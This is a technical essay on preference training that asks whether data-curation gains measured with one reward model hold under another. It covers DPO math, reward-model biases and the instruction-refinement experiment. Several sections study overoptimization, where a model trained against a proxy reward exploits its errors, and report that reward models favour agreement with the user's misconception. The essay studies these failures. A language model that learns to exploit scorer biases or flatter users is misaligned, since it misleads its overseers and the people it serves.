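# Whether gains from curated preference data carry over to a different reward model

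## How reward models select, label and judge preference data

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on pairs of responses to the same instruction, with one response marked as better. People can label the pairs, but they are slow and expensive, so a reward model now does much of the labeling. This is a second model, trained on such comparisons to give a response a score that stands in for human preference. Researchers also use reward models to find weak examples in the training data, which they remove or repair. They then report that a language model trained on the improved data beats one trained on the original. Often the same reward model both selects the data and judges the resulting language models. If it happens to give long answers higher scores, some of the reported improvement may come from that quirk and not from better data. Testing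 this requires replacing the reward model with another one, which means knowing exactly where in the process it is used.

### From instructions to preference pairs

The process starts with a set of instructions, such as those in UltraFeedback, a public dataset used in many of these experiments. The language model to be trained writes several responses to each instruction, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring response is labeled "chosen" and the lowest-scoring "rejected" to form a preference pair, and the language model then trains on these pairs. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe this as a popular way to avoid using human annotators.

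The number of responses sampled per instruction varies. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) sampled five and ranked them with the reward model PairRM. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) sampled two, so every response ends up in a pair. With larger samples, it starts to matter how extreme the paired responses are. Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per instruction from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The trained model won 43.1% of comparisons on a standard benchmark when they rejected the worst response, and 48.1% when they used the same reward model but rejected a response about two standard deviations below the average.

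### What the reward model's number means

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, ties the number to a preference. Write r(a) and r(b) for the scores of two responses to the same instruction. Then:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. To build a reward model, developers commonly take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole model so that the formula gives high probability to the annotators' choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the loss for one comparison as −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

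The formula uses only the difference between the scores, the margin, so adding ten to the score of every response to an instruction changes no predicted preference. Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison while scoring on quite different scales, and in practice the scales do differ. Xiao and colleagues plotted the scores of 400 responses to each of two prompts under two public reward models. ArmoRM's averages were 0.166 and 0.180, while Skywork's were 11.6 and 4.3. A cut-off that is usable with ArmoRM, such as "repair anything below 0.13", is meaningless with Skywork. Some reward models' outputs also don't work as Bradley-Terry scores. ArmoRM's scores for one prompt lie so close together that a typical difference of 0.01, put into the sigmoid, gives a preference probability of 50.2%, so its users rely on the order of the scores instead.

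### How DPO trains on the pairs

In earlier methods, the language model generated responses during training, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the language model to get higher scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without this reinforcement-learning stage.

Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal that reinforcement learning already had, which is a high average reward without much drift from a reference model. The reference is normally the language model as it stood before this training, and a constant β sets the price of drift. Let q(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to a response y, and p(y) the probability under the model in training. For any reward r, the best possible p has an exact form:

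p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that instruction add up to one. Turning the equation round expresses the reward through the two models:

r(y) = β log(p(y) / q(y)) + β log Z

Z is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But both responses in a pair have the same Z, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference of rewards, so Z cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair, which training averages over all pairs:

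loss = −log sigmoid( β log(p(chosen) / q(chosen)) − β log(p(rejected) / q(rejected)) )

The gradient of this loss raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently orders more wrongly. The implicit reward of a response is β log(p/q), and the weight on a pair is sigmoid(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen). At the start p equals q, so every pair has weight one half. The weight is about 0.05 when the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by three, and about 0.95 when the rejected response's is higher by three. This weighting does not distinguish difficult pairs from mislabelled ones, since both keep a high weight for as long as the model's ordering contradicts the label.

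The DPO loss does not include the reward model's scores. They only determine which response is used as the chosen one and which as the rejected one in each pair. A different reward model can therefore change DPO training only by reversing a pair or, where there were more than two candidates, by selecting different responses for it.

Some of the experiments also use SimPO, a variant of DPO by Meng and colleagues. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability per token, so it needs no reference model. Training pushes the chosen response's reward above the rejected response's by a set margin.

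### Three roles, one scorer

A scorer is any model that rates or compares responses, whether a reward model or a language model instructed to act as a judge. It can enter the process at three points.

The selector, S, determines which instructions or pairs to keep or rewrite, a step called curation. Lee and colleagues rewrite an instruction when the lower of its two response scores is below 0.13, and discard nothing. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, keep only the instructions whose sampled responses a reward model rates most unequally. The labeller, L, marks one response in each pair as chosen. The evaluator, E, grades the trained model.

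Suppose a single reward model, R, selects, labels and judges preference data. The instruction is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Response A is two plain, correct sentences. Response B is a page with headings and a small mistake in the physics. R gives A a score of 0.11 and B a score of 0.16.

- As selector, R applies the rule "keep an instruction if its two responses differ by at least 0.03". The margin is 0.05, so the instruction stays in.
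- As labeller, R marks B as chosen and A as rejected. Training makes pages with headings more likely.
- As evaluator, R compares the trained model, which now writes like B, with an older model that writes like A. It records a win, 0.16 to 0.11.

The selection, the label and the evaluation all depend on the same two scores. Suppose a second reward model, Q, scores A at 3.2 and B at 1.9. Using Q to label the pair would train the model towards A. Using Q to evaluate would turn the recorded win into a loss, even though the trained model and the text were the same. Using Q to select data would also keep the instruction, though the 0.03 in the rule would need to be replaced with a figure suited to Q's scale.

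Experiments seldom use the same model as selector, labeller and evaluator. Lee and colleagues used ArmoRM to select and label data in their main experiment, but used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as evaluators. Using separate models gives some protection against a single model's biases, though different scorers can share biases, and an evaluator may favour models related to it.

### What the benchmarks measure

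The evaluators in these experiments are mostly language models acting as judges, which usually read two responses side by side and pick the better one. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes reward models as scoring each response separately and preferring the one with the higher score. The case for relying on language model judges began with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

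A win rate is the share of test instructions on which the judge prefers the trained model's response to a fixed opponent's. At 50%, the two models are level. The figure means little unless the opponent is named, because 30% against GPT-4 Turbo is a much better result than 30% against GPT-3.5-turbo.

| Benchmark | Test instructions | Opponent | Judge | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, each with two turns | none for the score; GPT-3.5-turbo for the win rate in Lee and colleagues | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo; GPT-4o in Lee and colleagues | score from 1 to 10; win rate |
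| Evol-Instruct | 218 | GPT-3.5-turbo in Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o in Lee and colleagues | average score; win rate |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo; GPT-4o-mini in Lee and colleagues | raw and length-controlled win rate |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate |

MT-Bench tests short conversations in eight categories. Evol-Instruct comes from *WizardLM* (2023), where a language model wrote instructions at graded levels of difficulty. Its size of 218 is consistent with the percentages in *WizardLM*, which reports 28.0% (61 of 218) for its own model and 40.8% (89 of 218) for ChatGPT.

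On AlpacaEval, the judge outputs a probability that the trained model's response is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average over the 805 instructions. This win rate used to favor long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by giving GPT-4 Turbo, the benchmark's baseline, different prompts. Its win rate against its own default answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. Their correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model that wrote the response, the difference in length between the two responses, and the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline. They then set the length term to zero to get the predicted win rate for answers of equal length. With this length-controlled win rate, the same two prompts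 gave 41.9% and 51.6%, so the correction removes most but not all of the effect of length.

Arena-Hard draws its 500 prompts from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) grouped the 200,000 prompts by topic, used GPT-4 Turbo to rate their difficulty and quality, and took two prompts from each of 250 highly rated groups. The judge model writes its own answer before marking its preference between two responses on a five-point scale. It judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges can favour whichever response comes first.

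The four benchmarks differ considerably in how well they separate models. Li and colleagues compared 20 strong models and counted the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2%, and MT-Bench only 22.6%.

### Gain and retention

With the roles apart, the improvement from curation can have a precise definition. The gain is

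G(S, L, E) = E's score for the model trained on data that S curated and L labelled − E's score for the model trained on the uncurated data that L labelled

The gain from curation is the score with curated data minus the score with uncurated data, using the same labeller and evaluator for both. This is easy to get wrong when the labeller changes, because the uncurated data need new labels too. When Meng and colleagues replaced PairRM with ArmoRM as labeller, without any curation, their DPO-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 40.3% to 48.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Anyone who compared curated data under the new labeller with uncurated data under the old one would have attributed those roughly eight points to curation.

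Retention is the gain after one scorer is replaced, divided by the gain before. For a new labeller L′:

retention = G(S, L′, E) / G(S, L, E)

Retention is the gain after the reward model is swapped divided by the gain before, so a gain of 6 points that becomes 5 has a retention of 0.83. This ratio is a convenient summary, but it is unstable when the first gain is small. If the first gain is 0.4 points, a second gain of 0.8 gives a retention of 2 and a second gain of −0.4 gives −1, though both results could be noise around a true gain of zero. The ratio can also hide harm, since a method that lowers scores by 2 points both times has a retention of 1. And when the swapped reward model is the evaluator, the ratio may be meaningless because it may divide points on a ten-point scale by percentage points.

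Noise can make the retention ratio unreliable even when the first gain is fairly large. Meng and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.4 points for the win rates of trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0. If 1.3 is typical and errors are independent, the difference between two win rates has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so a gain must reach roughly 3.6 points to clear the usual 95% threshold. Under the same assumptions, the earlier gains of 6 and 5 points give a retention of 0.83 with an interval from about 0.05 to 1.6, which is consistent with either a near-total loss of the gain or a large increase. Judging all the models on the same instructions should reduce the errors somewhat, but differences between training runs, which these figures leave out, would increase them. MT-Bench win rates are noisier, since a win rate near 40% from 160 judgments, two for each question,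 has a standard deviation of almost 4 points before any subtraction. It is therefore better to look first at the two gains and their errors, and to compute the ratio only when the first gain is well above zero.

The swaps also require different amounts of work. Changing the evaluator requires no training, since another judge can grade the same responses. Changing the selector requires repeating the curation and training one more model. Changing the labeller requires training two models, one on curated and one on uncurated data, both with fresh labels. "A different reward model" can mean any of these changes, or two at once, and they test different things, so for each experiment we need to identify which of the three roles changed and whether the gain remained.

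## Why a gain can depend on the reward model that produced it

Replacing a reward model changes a gain when part of that gain came from the model's own mistakes. To work out how large that part might be, split a score into three:

score = true quality + shared bias + private error

True quality is how good the response is for the people who will read it. Shared bias is error that other scorers also make, such as extra points for bullet lists from every reward model that learned from the same annotators. Private error is error that only one scorer makes. Some of it is close to random, such as a slightly higher or lower score because of an odd word, and some is systematic, such as a bonus for headings that no other scorer gives. In the earlier example of the blue sky, R scored the page with headings higher than the two plain sentences, and Q did the opposite. Shared bias changes a response's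 score equally under both scorers, so it can't cause this disagreement, and at least one of them must have made a private error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use nearly the same split but add an offset, the amount by which a judge overrates or underrates every response to a given instruction. The offset cancels when a labeller compares two responses to the same instruction, but it does affect a selector that compares instructions with each other, as Lee and colleagues' cut-off of 0.13 does.

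### Selection keeps lucky errors

Suppose a selector scores a large pool of responses and keeps the top 30%. A response can get in because it is good or because the selector overrated it, so overrated responses make up a larger share of the kept set than of the pool. A second scorer won't necessarily overrate the same responses, so it measures a smaller improvement.

We can put numbers on this by assuming that the three parts are independent and normally distributed, and that quality and shared bias count equally for both scorers. We standardise both scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We also assume that quality makes up 0.4 of each score's variance, shared bias 0.2 and private error 0.4. The two scorers have quality and shared bias in common, so their scores correlate at 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

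The top 30% of a standard normal distribution begins at 0.524. The average above that point is the height of the curve there divided by the share kept, 0.348 / 0.30 = 1.16. Selection therefore raises the first scorer's average by 1.16 standard deviations. Under these assumptions each part of the score rises in proportion to its share of the variance:

| Part of the score | Share of variance | Rise under the first scorer | Rise under the second scorer |
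|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Shared bias | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| First scorer's private error | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Total (before rounding the parts) | 1.0 | 1.16 | 0.70 |

Measured with the second scorer, the rise is 0.70, or 1.16 times the correlation. This measurement excludes the first scorer's private error, though the overrated responses are still in the data. It includes all the bias the two scorers share, which makes up a third of this 0.70 rise.

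A stricter cut raises all the gains in the same proportion. Keeping the top 10% lifts the first score by 1.75 and the second by 1.05, of which 0.70 is quality. The same arithmetic applies to the bottom of the pool, where the worst 30% average −1.16 under the first scorer and −0.70 under the second. Responses that a selector marks for repair will therefore score higher on average under another scorer, even before anyone repairs them. Some selectors instead rank instructions by how much their responses' scores vary, but scoring errors affect that statistic too.

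If the shares are instead 0.6 for quality, zero for shared bias and 0.4 for private error, the correlation is still 0.6 and the second scorer still finds a rise of 0.70, but all of that rise is now quality. Nobody could distinguish the two cases from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that counting any pattern of overrating as quality, and subtracting it from every judge's error, leaves every score unchanged. Measuring how much the scorers err together therefore requires outside evidence, such as human judgments or answers that a program can check. Averaging several reward models has the same limit, since it reduces private error but leaves shared bias in place.

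When an improvement remains under a second reward model, errors specific to the first can't explain the part that remains, but biases shared by both models still could.

### How often two labellers agree

A labeller uses only the sign of the margin. Suppose two labellers' margins are normally distributed around zero (which response comes first in a pair is arbitrary) and correlate at ρ. Then the share of pairs that they label the same way is

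agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

The formula can be understood geometrically. Two correlated normal margins behave like a random point's positions measured along two directions in a plane, separated by an angle of arccos(ρ). The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the margins have opposite signs when it falls in one of two wedges, each with that angle. At ρ = 0.6 the angle is 53 degrees, so the wedges cover 106 of the 360 degrees, and the labellers disagree on 29.5% of pairs. Even at a correlation of 0.9, they would disagree on about one pair in seven.

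Most reversals happen where margins are small. If the first labeller's margin is m standard deviations, the second labeller agrees with probability Φ(ρm / √(1 − ρ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ρ = 0.6, this probability is 53% when m is 0.1, 77% when m is 1 and 93% when m is 2. A curation rule that keeps pairs with large margins will therefore keep labels that another reward model would usually agree with.

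A label can be wrong even when two labellers agree on it. With the shares from the table (0.4, 0.2 and 0.4), each labeller picks the truly better response in 72% of pairs, and when the two agree, they are right 81% of the time. Without shared bias (0.6, 0 and 0.4), these figures rise to 78% and 90%, though the labellers agree on 70.5% of pairs in both cases.

The ρ in the formula has to come from score margins between responses to the same instruction, not from scores pooled over many instructions. Much of a pooled correlation can arise because some instructions are easier to answer well, which raises both scorers' scores but doesn't help a labeller choose between responses to the same instruction. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 audit by Landesberg, on 5,000 prompts with four responses each, which found that a judge's overall correlation badly overstated its value for picking among responses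 to the same prompt.

### Biases in current reward models

A second scorer exposes a bias only if it doesn't share that bias. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that scorers share some biases but not others.

Reward models differ in how they treat length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. Padding raised the correct answer's average length from about 171 words to 477. It also changed how often each of the five models ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, though it should have made no difference. An older model built on DeBERTa performed at chance on the unpadded answers but usually ranked the padded correct answers above the wrong ones. Several newer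 models penalised padding, so a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Someone who selected data with the DeBERTa model and then checked the result with one of the newer models would see any advantage from padding disappear or even become a penalty.

A raw correlation between length and reward doesn't establish a bias, though. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which scores rise with length when the extra words carry real information, and concludes that part of the correlation is legitimate. Fein and colleagues count Skywork-Llama-8B among the overcorrected models, yet its rewards still correlated with length at 0.27 on a general benchmark, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model.

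Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) rewrote responses to strengthen one stylistic feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. They compared the choices of four reward models and three commercial language models with human votes on 100 pairs per feature. The models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People often liked the lists too, and the reward models went against the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they went against it on more than half. Over all the features, the correlation between the features and a strong reward model's choices was +0.36, while the correlation with people's choices was −0.12.

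All four of those reward models were trained on the same collection of comparisons, assembled by the developer Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 of these comparisons, when only one response had a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Training on the same annotators' choices could plausibly give reward models built on Gemma and on Llama the same bias. The evidence is weaker because Bharadwaj and colleagues report averages over the four models, which don't establish that each model has each bias to the same degree. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds the number of paragraphs to the style features that can affect a score.

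Fluency is harder to isolate, and the nearest measurement is how probable a text is under a language model. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable 4,800 responses were under that model compared with a panel of others. All five reward models' scores correlated weakly with this relative probability, at about 0.1 on average, but the correlations for particular language models reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. A response can therefore gain or lose points for reading like a particular model's output, which is one reason an evaluator may give higher scores to models related to it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models, including ArmoRM and several from Skywork, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing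 ever?" The models overvalued frequent tokens, and their scores differed so much, even between models from the same developer, that Christian and colleagues reject the idea that reward models are interchangeable. The differences may be smaller for ordinary responses, which are very unlike one-word answers.

Some biases seem to be common across reward models. All five reward models in Fein and colleagues' study ranked a wrong answer higher when it was stated bluntly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure." Adding a similar hedge to the start of correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. On questions where the models had ranked the right answer first, they switched to a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases when the user suggested it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts containing a misconception.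 Agreement earned the higher average reward on a similar share of prompts across quite different reward models. A gain from flattery would therefore probably survive a switch from one of these models to another.

The amount of error two scorers share depends heavily on which two you compare. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested language-model judges on 400 preference pairs. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading commercial judges from different companies, but at only 0.07 between those judges and open-weight ones. In the worked example, the correlation is about 0.27 if each label is counted as right or wrong. It would still be 0.13 with no shared bias, because pairs of nearly equal quality are hard for every scorer. Difficult pairs therefore partly explain a positive correlation of errors, and the 2026 experiment does not identify the cause.

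*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often models give the same wrong answer. In one large set of results, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% for random guessing. The rate was higher for models with the same developer or base architecture, for models of similar size, and for more accurate models. These were general language models answering test questions, so the numbers may not carry over to reward models. They are still a reason to check a replacement reward model's base model and training data before treating its scores as independent evidence.

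### Pushing harder on one score

Selecting the top 30% is a mild use of a reward model. The best-known experiment on stronger use is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models of the GPT-3 generation. It measured how true quality changes as a language model is trained to score higher and higher on a reward model. Human labels for every step would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with both reward models.

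One of their two methods was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, has the language model write n responses and return the one that the proxy scores highest. This is selection in its purest form, and with n = 5 it is how Meng and colleagues obtained their chosen responses. To measure how far a method moves the output from where it began, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n depends only on n:

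KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

With n = 5 this is 0.81, and with n = 60,000 it is 10. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, set to zero at the start, then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. The curve starts with slope α, peaks at d = α / 2β, and returns to its starting level at d = α / β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it with runs up to n = 60,000. The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and proxies with more training data generally did too. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

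The fall is a problem for the calculation in the table. Gao and colleagues derive the same rule of proportions: if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent normal noise, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, this many points of gold score:

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

With 0.4 of the variance for quality and 0.6 for the two kinds of error together, the fraction is 0.4, so the rise of 1.16 included 0.46 of quality. The fraction is always positive, so under these assumptions more selection can never lower quality. But the gold score did drop, which means the assumptions must fail somewhere. Gao and colleagues favour the explanation that strong optimisation produces text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in every comparison the proxy learned from, it will keep rewarding length after length has stopped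 helping. The normal model is reasonable for moderate selection but overestimates the quality gained from extreme selection.

The proxies learned from the gold model's labels, so they also learned any bias in the gold model, and the experiment then counted that bias as quality. It therefore cannot separate quality from shared bias and measures only the remaining error. Gao and colleagues warn that results from this artificial setting might not transfer, because reward models may be substantially correlated with one another.

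### Repeated rounds of training

One remedy is to update the reward model as the language model changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using the same kind of simulation. The language model had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the current language model generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy on the labels and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They used eight random seeds for nearly every variant.

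The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the language model reached a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive at such distances for the variants that restarted from the original language model. The most reliable method was to pool the labels from all rounds for the proxy and restart the language model from its original checkpoint each time. When training instead continued from the latest language model, the model overfitted the proxy for a second time, and its average gold score then never got above zero in the last two rounds. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and every variant still showed some overoptimisation after four.

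New labels helped because they covered the responses that the language model had begun to write, where the old proxy's errors caused problems. Repeating selection and training with an unchanged selector does not correct those errors. Since the gold model supplied both the labels and the final grade, further rounds could only make the proxy match the gold model more closely, including any bias the gold model had.

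### What changes when selection happens once

Curating a dataset once puts much less pressure on the score than reinforcement learning does. The selector chooses from existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces responses unlike those that anyone labelled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats this shift as the central risk of preference training. Under the normal model, the best of five responses scores 1.16 standard deviations above average, the same as the average for the top 30% of a pool. The best of 200 scores 2.75 above, and the best of 60,000 about 4.3. With the shares from the table, error accounts for 0.6 of each figure, so the selector overstates quality by 0.70, 1.65 and roughly 2.6 standard deviations. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper bound on this overstatement that grows only with the square root of log K, where K is the number of candidates.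 Ordinary curation is at the low end of this range, so one would expect it to exaggerate a gain more often than it does harm.

The errors have the same source in both cases, and training on the selected data can strengthen some of them. Random errors favour different things in different pairs, so they mostly weaken the signal. A systematic bonus for headings, however, favours them in thousands of pairs, and DPO can learn that preference. The ratio of 0.70 to 1.16 therefore doesn't predict retention. It describes the selected data, while retention concerns new responses from a trained model, and the random part of the error doesn't carry over to those. Suppose half of the private error in the example is random and half is systematic, and training removes the random half and passes on everything else in proportion. Changing the evaluator from the selector's own model to a second scorer would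 then give a retention of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, rather than the 0.6 suggested by the data alone.

Changing the selector can leave the expected gain unchanged, even when the old and new selectors make different errors. Suppose the evaluator measures only true quality. Either of the two scorers in the example, used as selector, raises the quality of the data by 0.46, so the expected retention is 1. This holds even though 0.4 of each selector's variance is private error, which leads each to keep some responses that the other would not. If quality made up only 0.3 of the variance of the new selector's scores, the rise on the same scale would be 1.16 × √(0.3 × 0.4) = 0.40, and the gain would probably shrink with it. A smaller gain after a change of selector can therefore mean that the new model is worse at recognising good data, rather than that the original gain depended on a quirk of the old model.

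## The instruction-refinement experiment with a second reward model

Lee and colleagues tested whether the gain from curation depends on the reward model. Their method rewrites weak instructions, and in the main version ArmoRM both picks the instructions to rewrite and labels the preference pairs. They then replaced ArmoRM with an older reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, first only for labelling and later for both tasks. With Llama-3-8B and DPO, the gain on length-controlled AlpacaEval was 6.88 points when ArmoRM did both tasks, 2.15 when the OpenAssistant model did only the labelling, and 0.64 when it did both. With SimPO, the corresponding gains were 4.40, 0.99 and 5.77 points. The DPO results suggest that the gain depended mostly on ArmoRM, but the 5.77-point gain with SimPO suggests that it did not.

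### How the refinement loop works

The experiment starts from 32,000 instructions drawn at random from UltraFeedback. Each one goes through a loop:

1. The language model to be trained writes two responses, and the selector, normally ArmoRM, scores both.
2. If the lower score is under 0.13, GPT-4o rates the instruction from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and answerability, and adds a short note on each.
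3. GPT-4o rewrites the instruction in the light of these notes.
4. The language model writes two new responses, and the selector scores them.
5. The loop returns to step 2 until the lower score reaches 0.13 or GPT-4o has rewritten the instruction three times.

The labeller then marks one response in the final pair as chosen. One of the original instructions asks how long the needle inside the monkey's ear is. Llama answered 2 cm in one response and 2.5 cm in the other, without any basis for either. GPT-4o's version asks for the typical length of needles used in veterinary procedures on monkeys' ears, and the new responses name procedures and give plausible lengths.

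In a sample of 60 instructions, annotators judged that rewriting kept the intent in 66.7%, changed a constraint or the format in 21.7%, and produced a different task in 8.3%. They reached no majority on the rest.

It is unclear how many instructions GPT-4o rewrote. Lee and colleagues describe 0.13 as the cut-off for roughly the top 30% of initial scores, but elsewhere they write that GPT-4o refines about 30% of instructions. These can't both be right, because if 70% of responses score below 0.13, then the lower-scoring response falls below it for at least 70% of instructions. The average lower score was 0.100 before refinement and 0.114 after, still under the threshold, so it is more likely that GPT-4o rewrote most of the dataset than only a weak minority.

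Rewriting instructions doesn't by itself guarantee an improvement. The model trained on paraphrased instructions scored 9.75% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 11.90% for the model trained on the unchanged data. Using R.I.P., a filter that discards weak prompts, also led to a lower score, 8.63%.

### Stopping at a lucky score

The loop tends to exaggerate improvement because it resamples until a noisy score passes a threshold, then keeps the pair that passed. Suppose an instruction's lower score averages 0.12 over many samples, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.02, and GPT-4o's rewrites change nothing. Each new pair has a 31% chance of reaching 0.13. With the first pair and up to three replacements, 77% of such instructions pass. Their average recorded score, including the failures, rises from 0.120 to 0.135, even though fresh pairs for the same instructions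 would still average 0.120.

Part of that rise would be real. Some responses to an instruction are better than others, and a pair that passes probably contains better ones, so the training data do improve, but because of the resampling rather than the new wording. The rest is ArmoRM's error. With the shares from the earlier worked example, 40% of the rise would be private error that wouldn't appear in a second model's scores. The reported increase from 0.100 to 0.114 therefore doesn't measure how much the instructions improved. The obvious control is to resample responses up to three times without rewriting anything, but Lee and colleagues report no such run.

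The paper also compares GPT-4o's rewrites with and without the seven criteria. In this comparison, GPT-4o rewrote every instruction exactly once, with no threshold or stopping rule. The DPO model trained on the rewrites made with the criteria scored 19.54% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, 7.64 points above the 11.90% baseline. The gain was 4.33 points without the criteria and 6.88 points with the loop. So the trained model's improvement doesn't require lucky stopping.

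When every instruction is rewritten once, ArmoRM selects nothing and only labels the pairs, yet the gain is as large as before. ArmoRM's selection errors are therefore unlikely to be the main source of the gain. Its labelling errors still could be, which makes replacing the labeller the more interesting of the two reward-model swaps.

### Three combinations of selector and labeller

All the runs in the following table trained Llama-3-8B.

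| Selector | Labeller | Training method | Original data | Refined data | Gain in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | ArmoRM | DPO | 11.90 | 18.78 | +6.88 |
| ArmoRM | ArmoRM | SimPO | 15.90 | 20.30 | +4.40 |
| ArmoRM | OpenAssistant | DPO | 11.71 | 13.86 | +2.15 |
| ArmoRM | OpenAssistant | SimPO | 12.32 | 13.31 | +0.99 |
| OpenAssistant | OpenAssistant | DPO | 16.56 | 17.20 | +0.64 |
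| OpenAssistant | OpenAssistant | SimPO | 8.07 | 13.84 | +5.77 |

When only the labeller changes, retention is 31% for DPO (2.15 / 6.88) and 23% for SimPO (0.99 / 4.40). ArmoRM still selects in those runs, so they can't show what happens to a gain when ArmoRM is removed entirely. With OpenAssistant in both roles, retention is 9% for DPO and 131% for SimPO, so it doesn't appear stable.

The other five measures give a more mixed picture:

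| Selector / labeller | Training method | MT-Bench win rate | MT-Bench score | Evol-Instruct win rate | Evol-Instruct score | AlpacaEval raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM / ArmoRM | DPO | +8.1 | +0.47 | +2.5 | +0.24 | +2.95 |
| ArmoRM / ArmoRM | SimPO | +0.6 | +0.30 | +3.7 | +0.09 | +0.54 |
| ArmoRM / OpenAssistant | DPO | −1.0 | +0.13 | +6.7 | −0.06 | +0.09 |
| ArmoRM / OpenAssistant | SimPO | +7.2 | −0.19 | +5.9 | +0.07 | −0.38 |
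| OpenAssistant / OpenAssistant | DPO | −1.3 | −0.25 | +0.9 | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| OpenAssistant / OpenAssistant | SimPO | 0.0 | +0.07 | +3.5 | −0.07 | +3.14 |

Across the two tables, all 12 measures improve with ArmoRM in both roles. With OpenAssistant only as the labeller, 8 of 12 improve, and with OpenAssistant in both roles, 7 improve and one ties. On Evol-Instruct, however, the win-rate gains grew after the change of labeller, from 2.5 to 6.7 points for DPO and from 3.7 to 5.9 for SimPO. With Evol-Instruct as the main benchmark, retention would be well above 100%.

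Lee and colleagues conclude from the labeller swap that the benefit is not specific to one reward model's bias. In an appendix on the runs with OpenAssistant in both roles, they add that the size and consistency of the improvement depend on the reward signal.

### How much of this is sampling error

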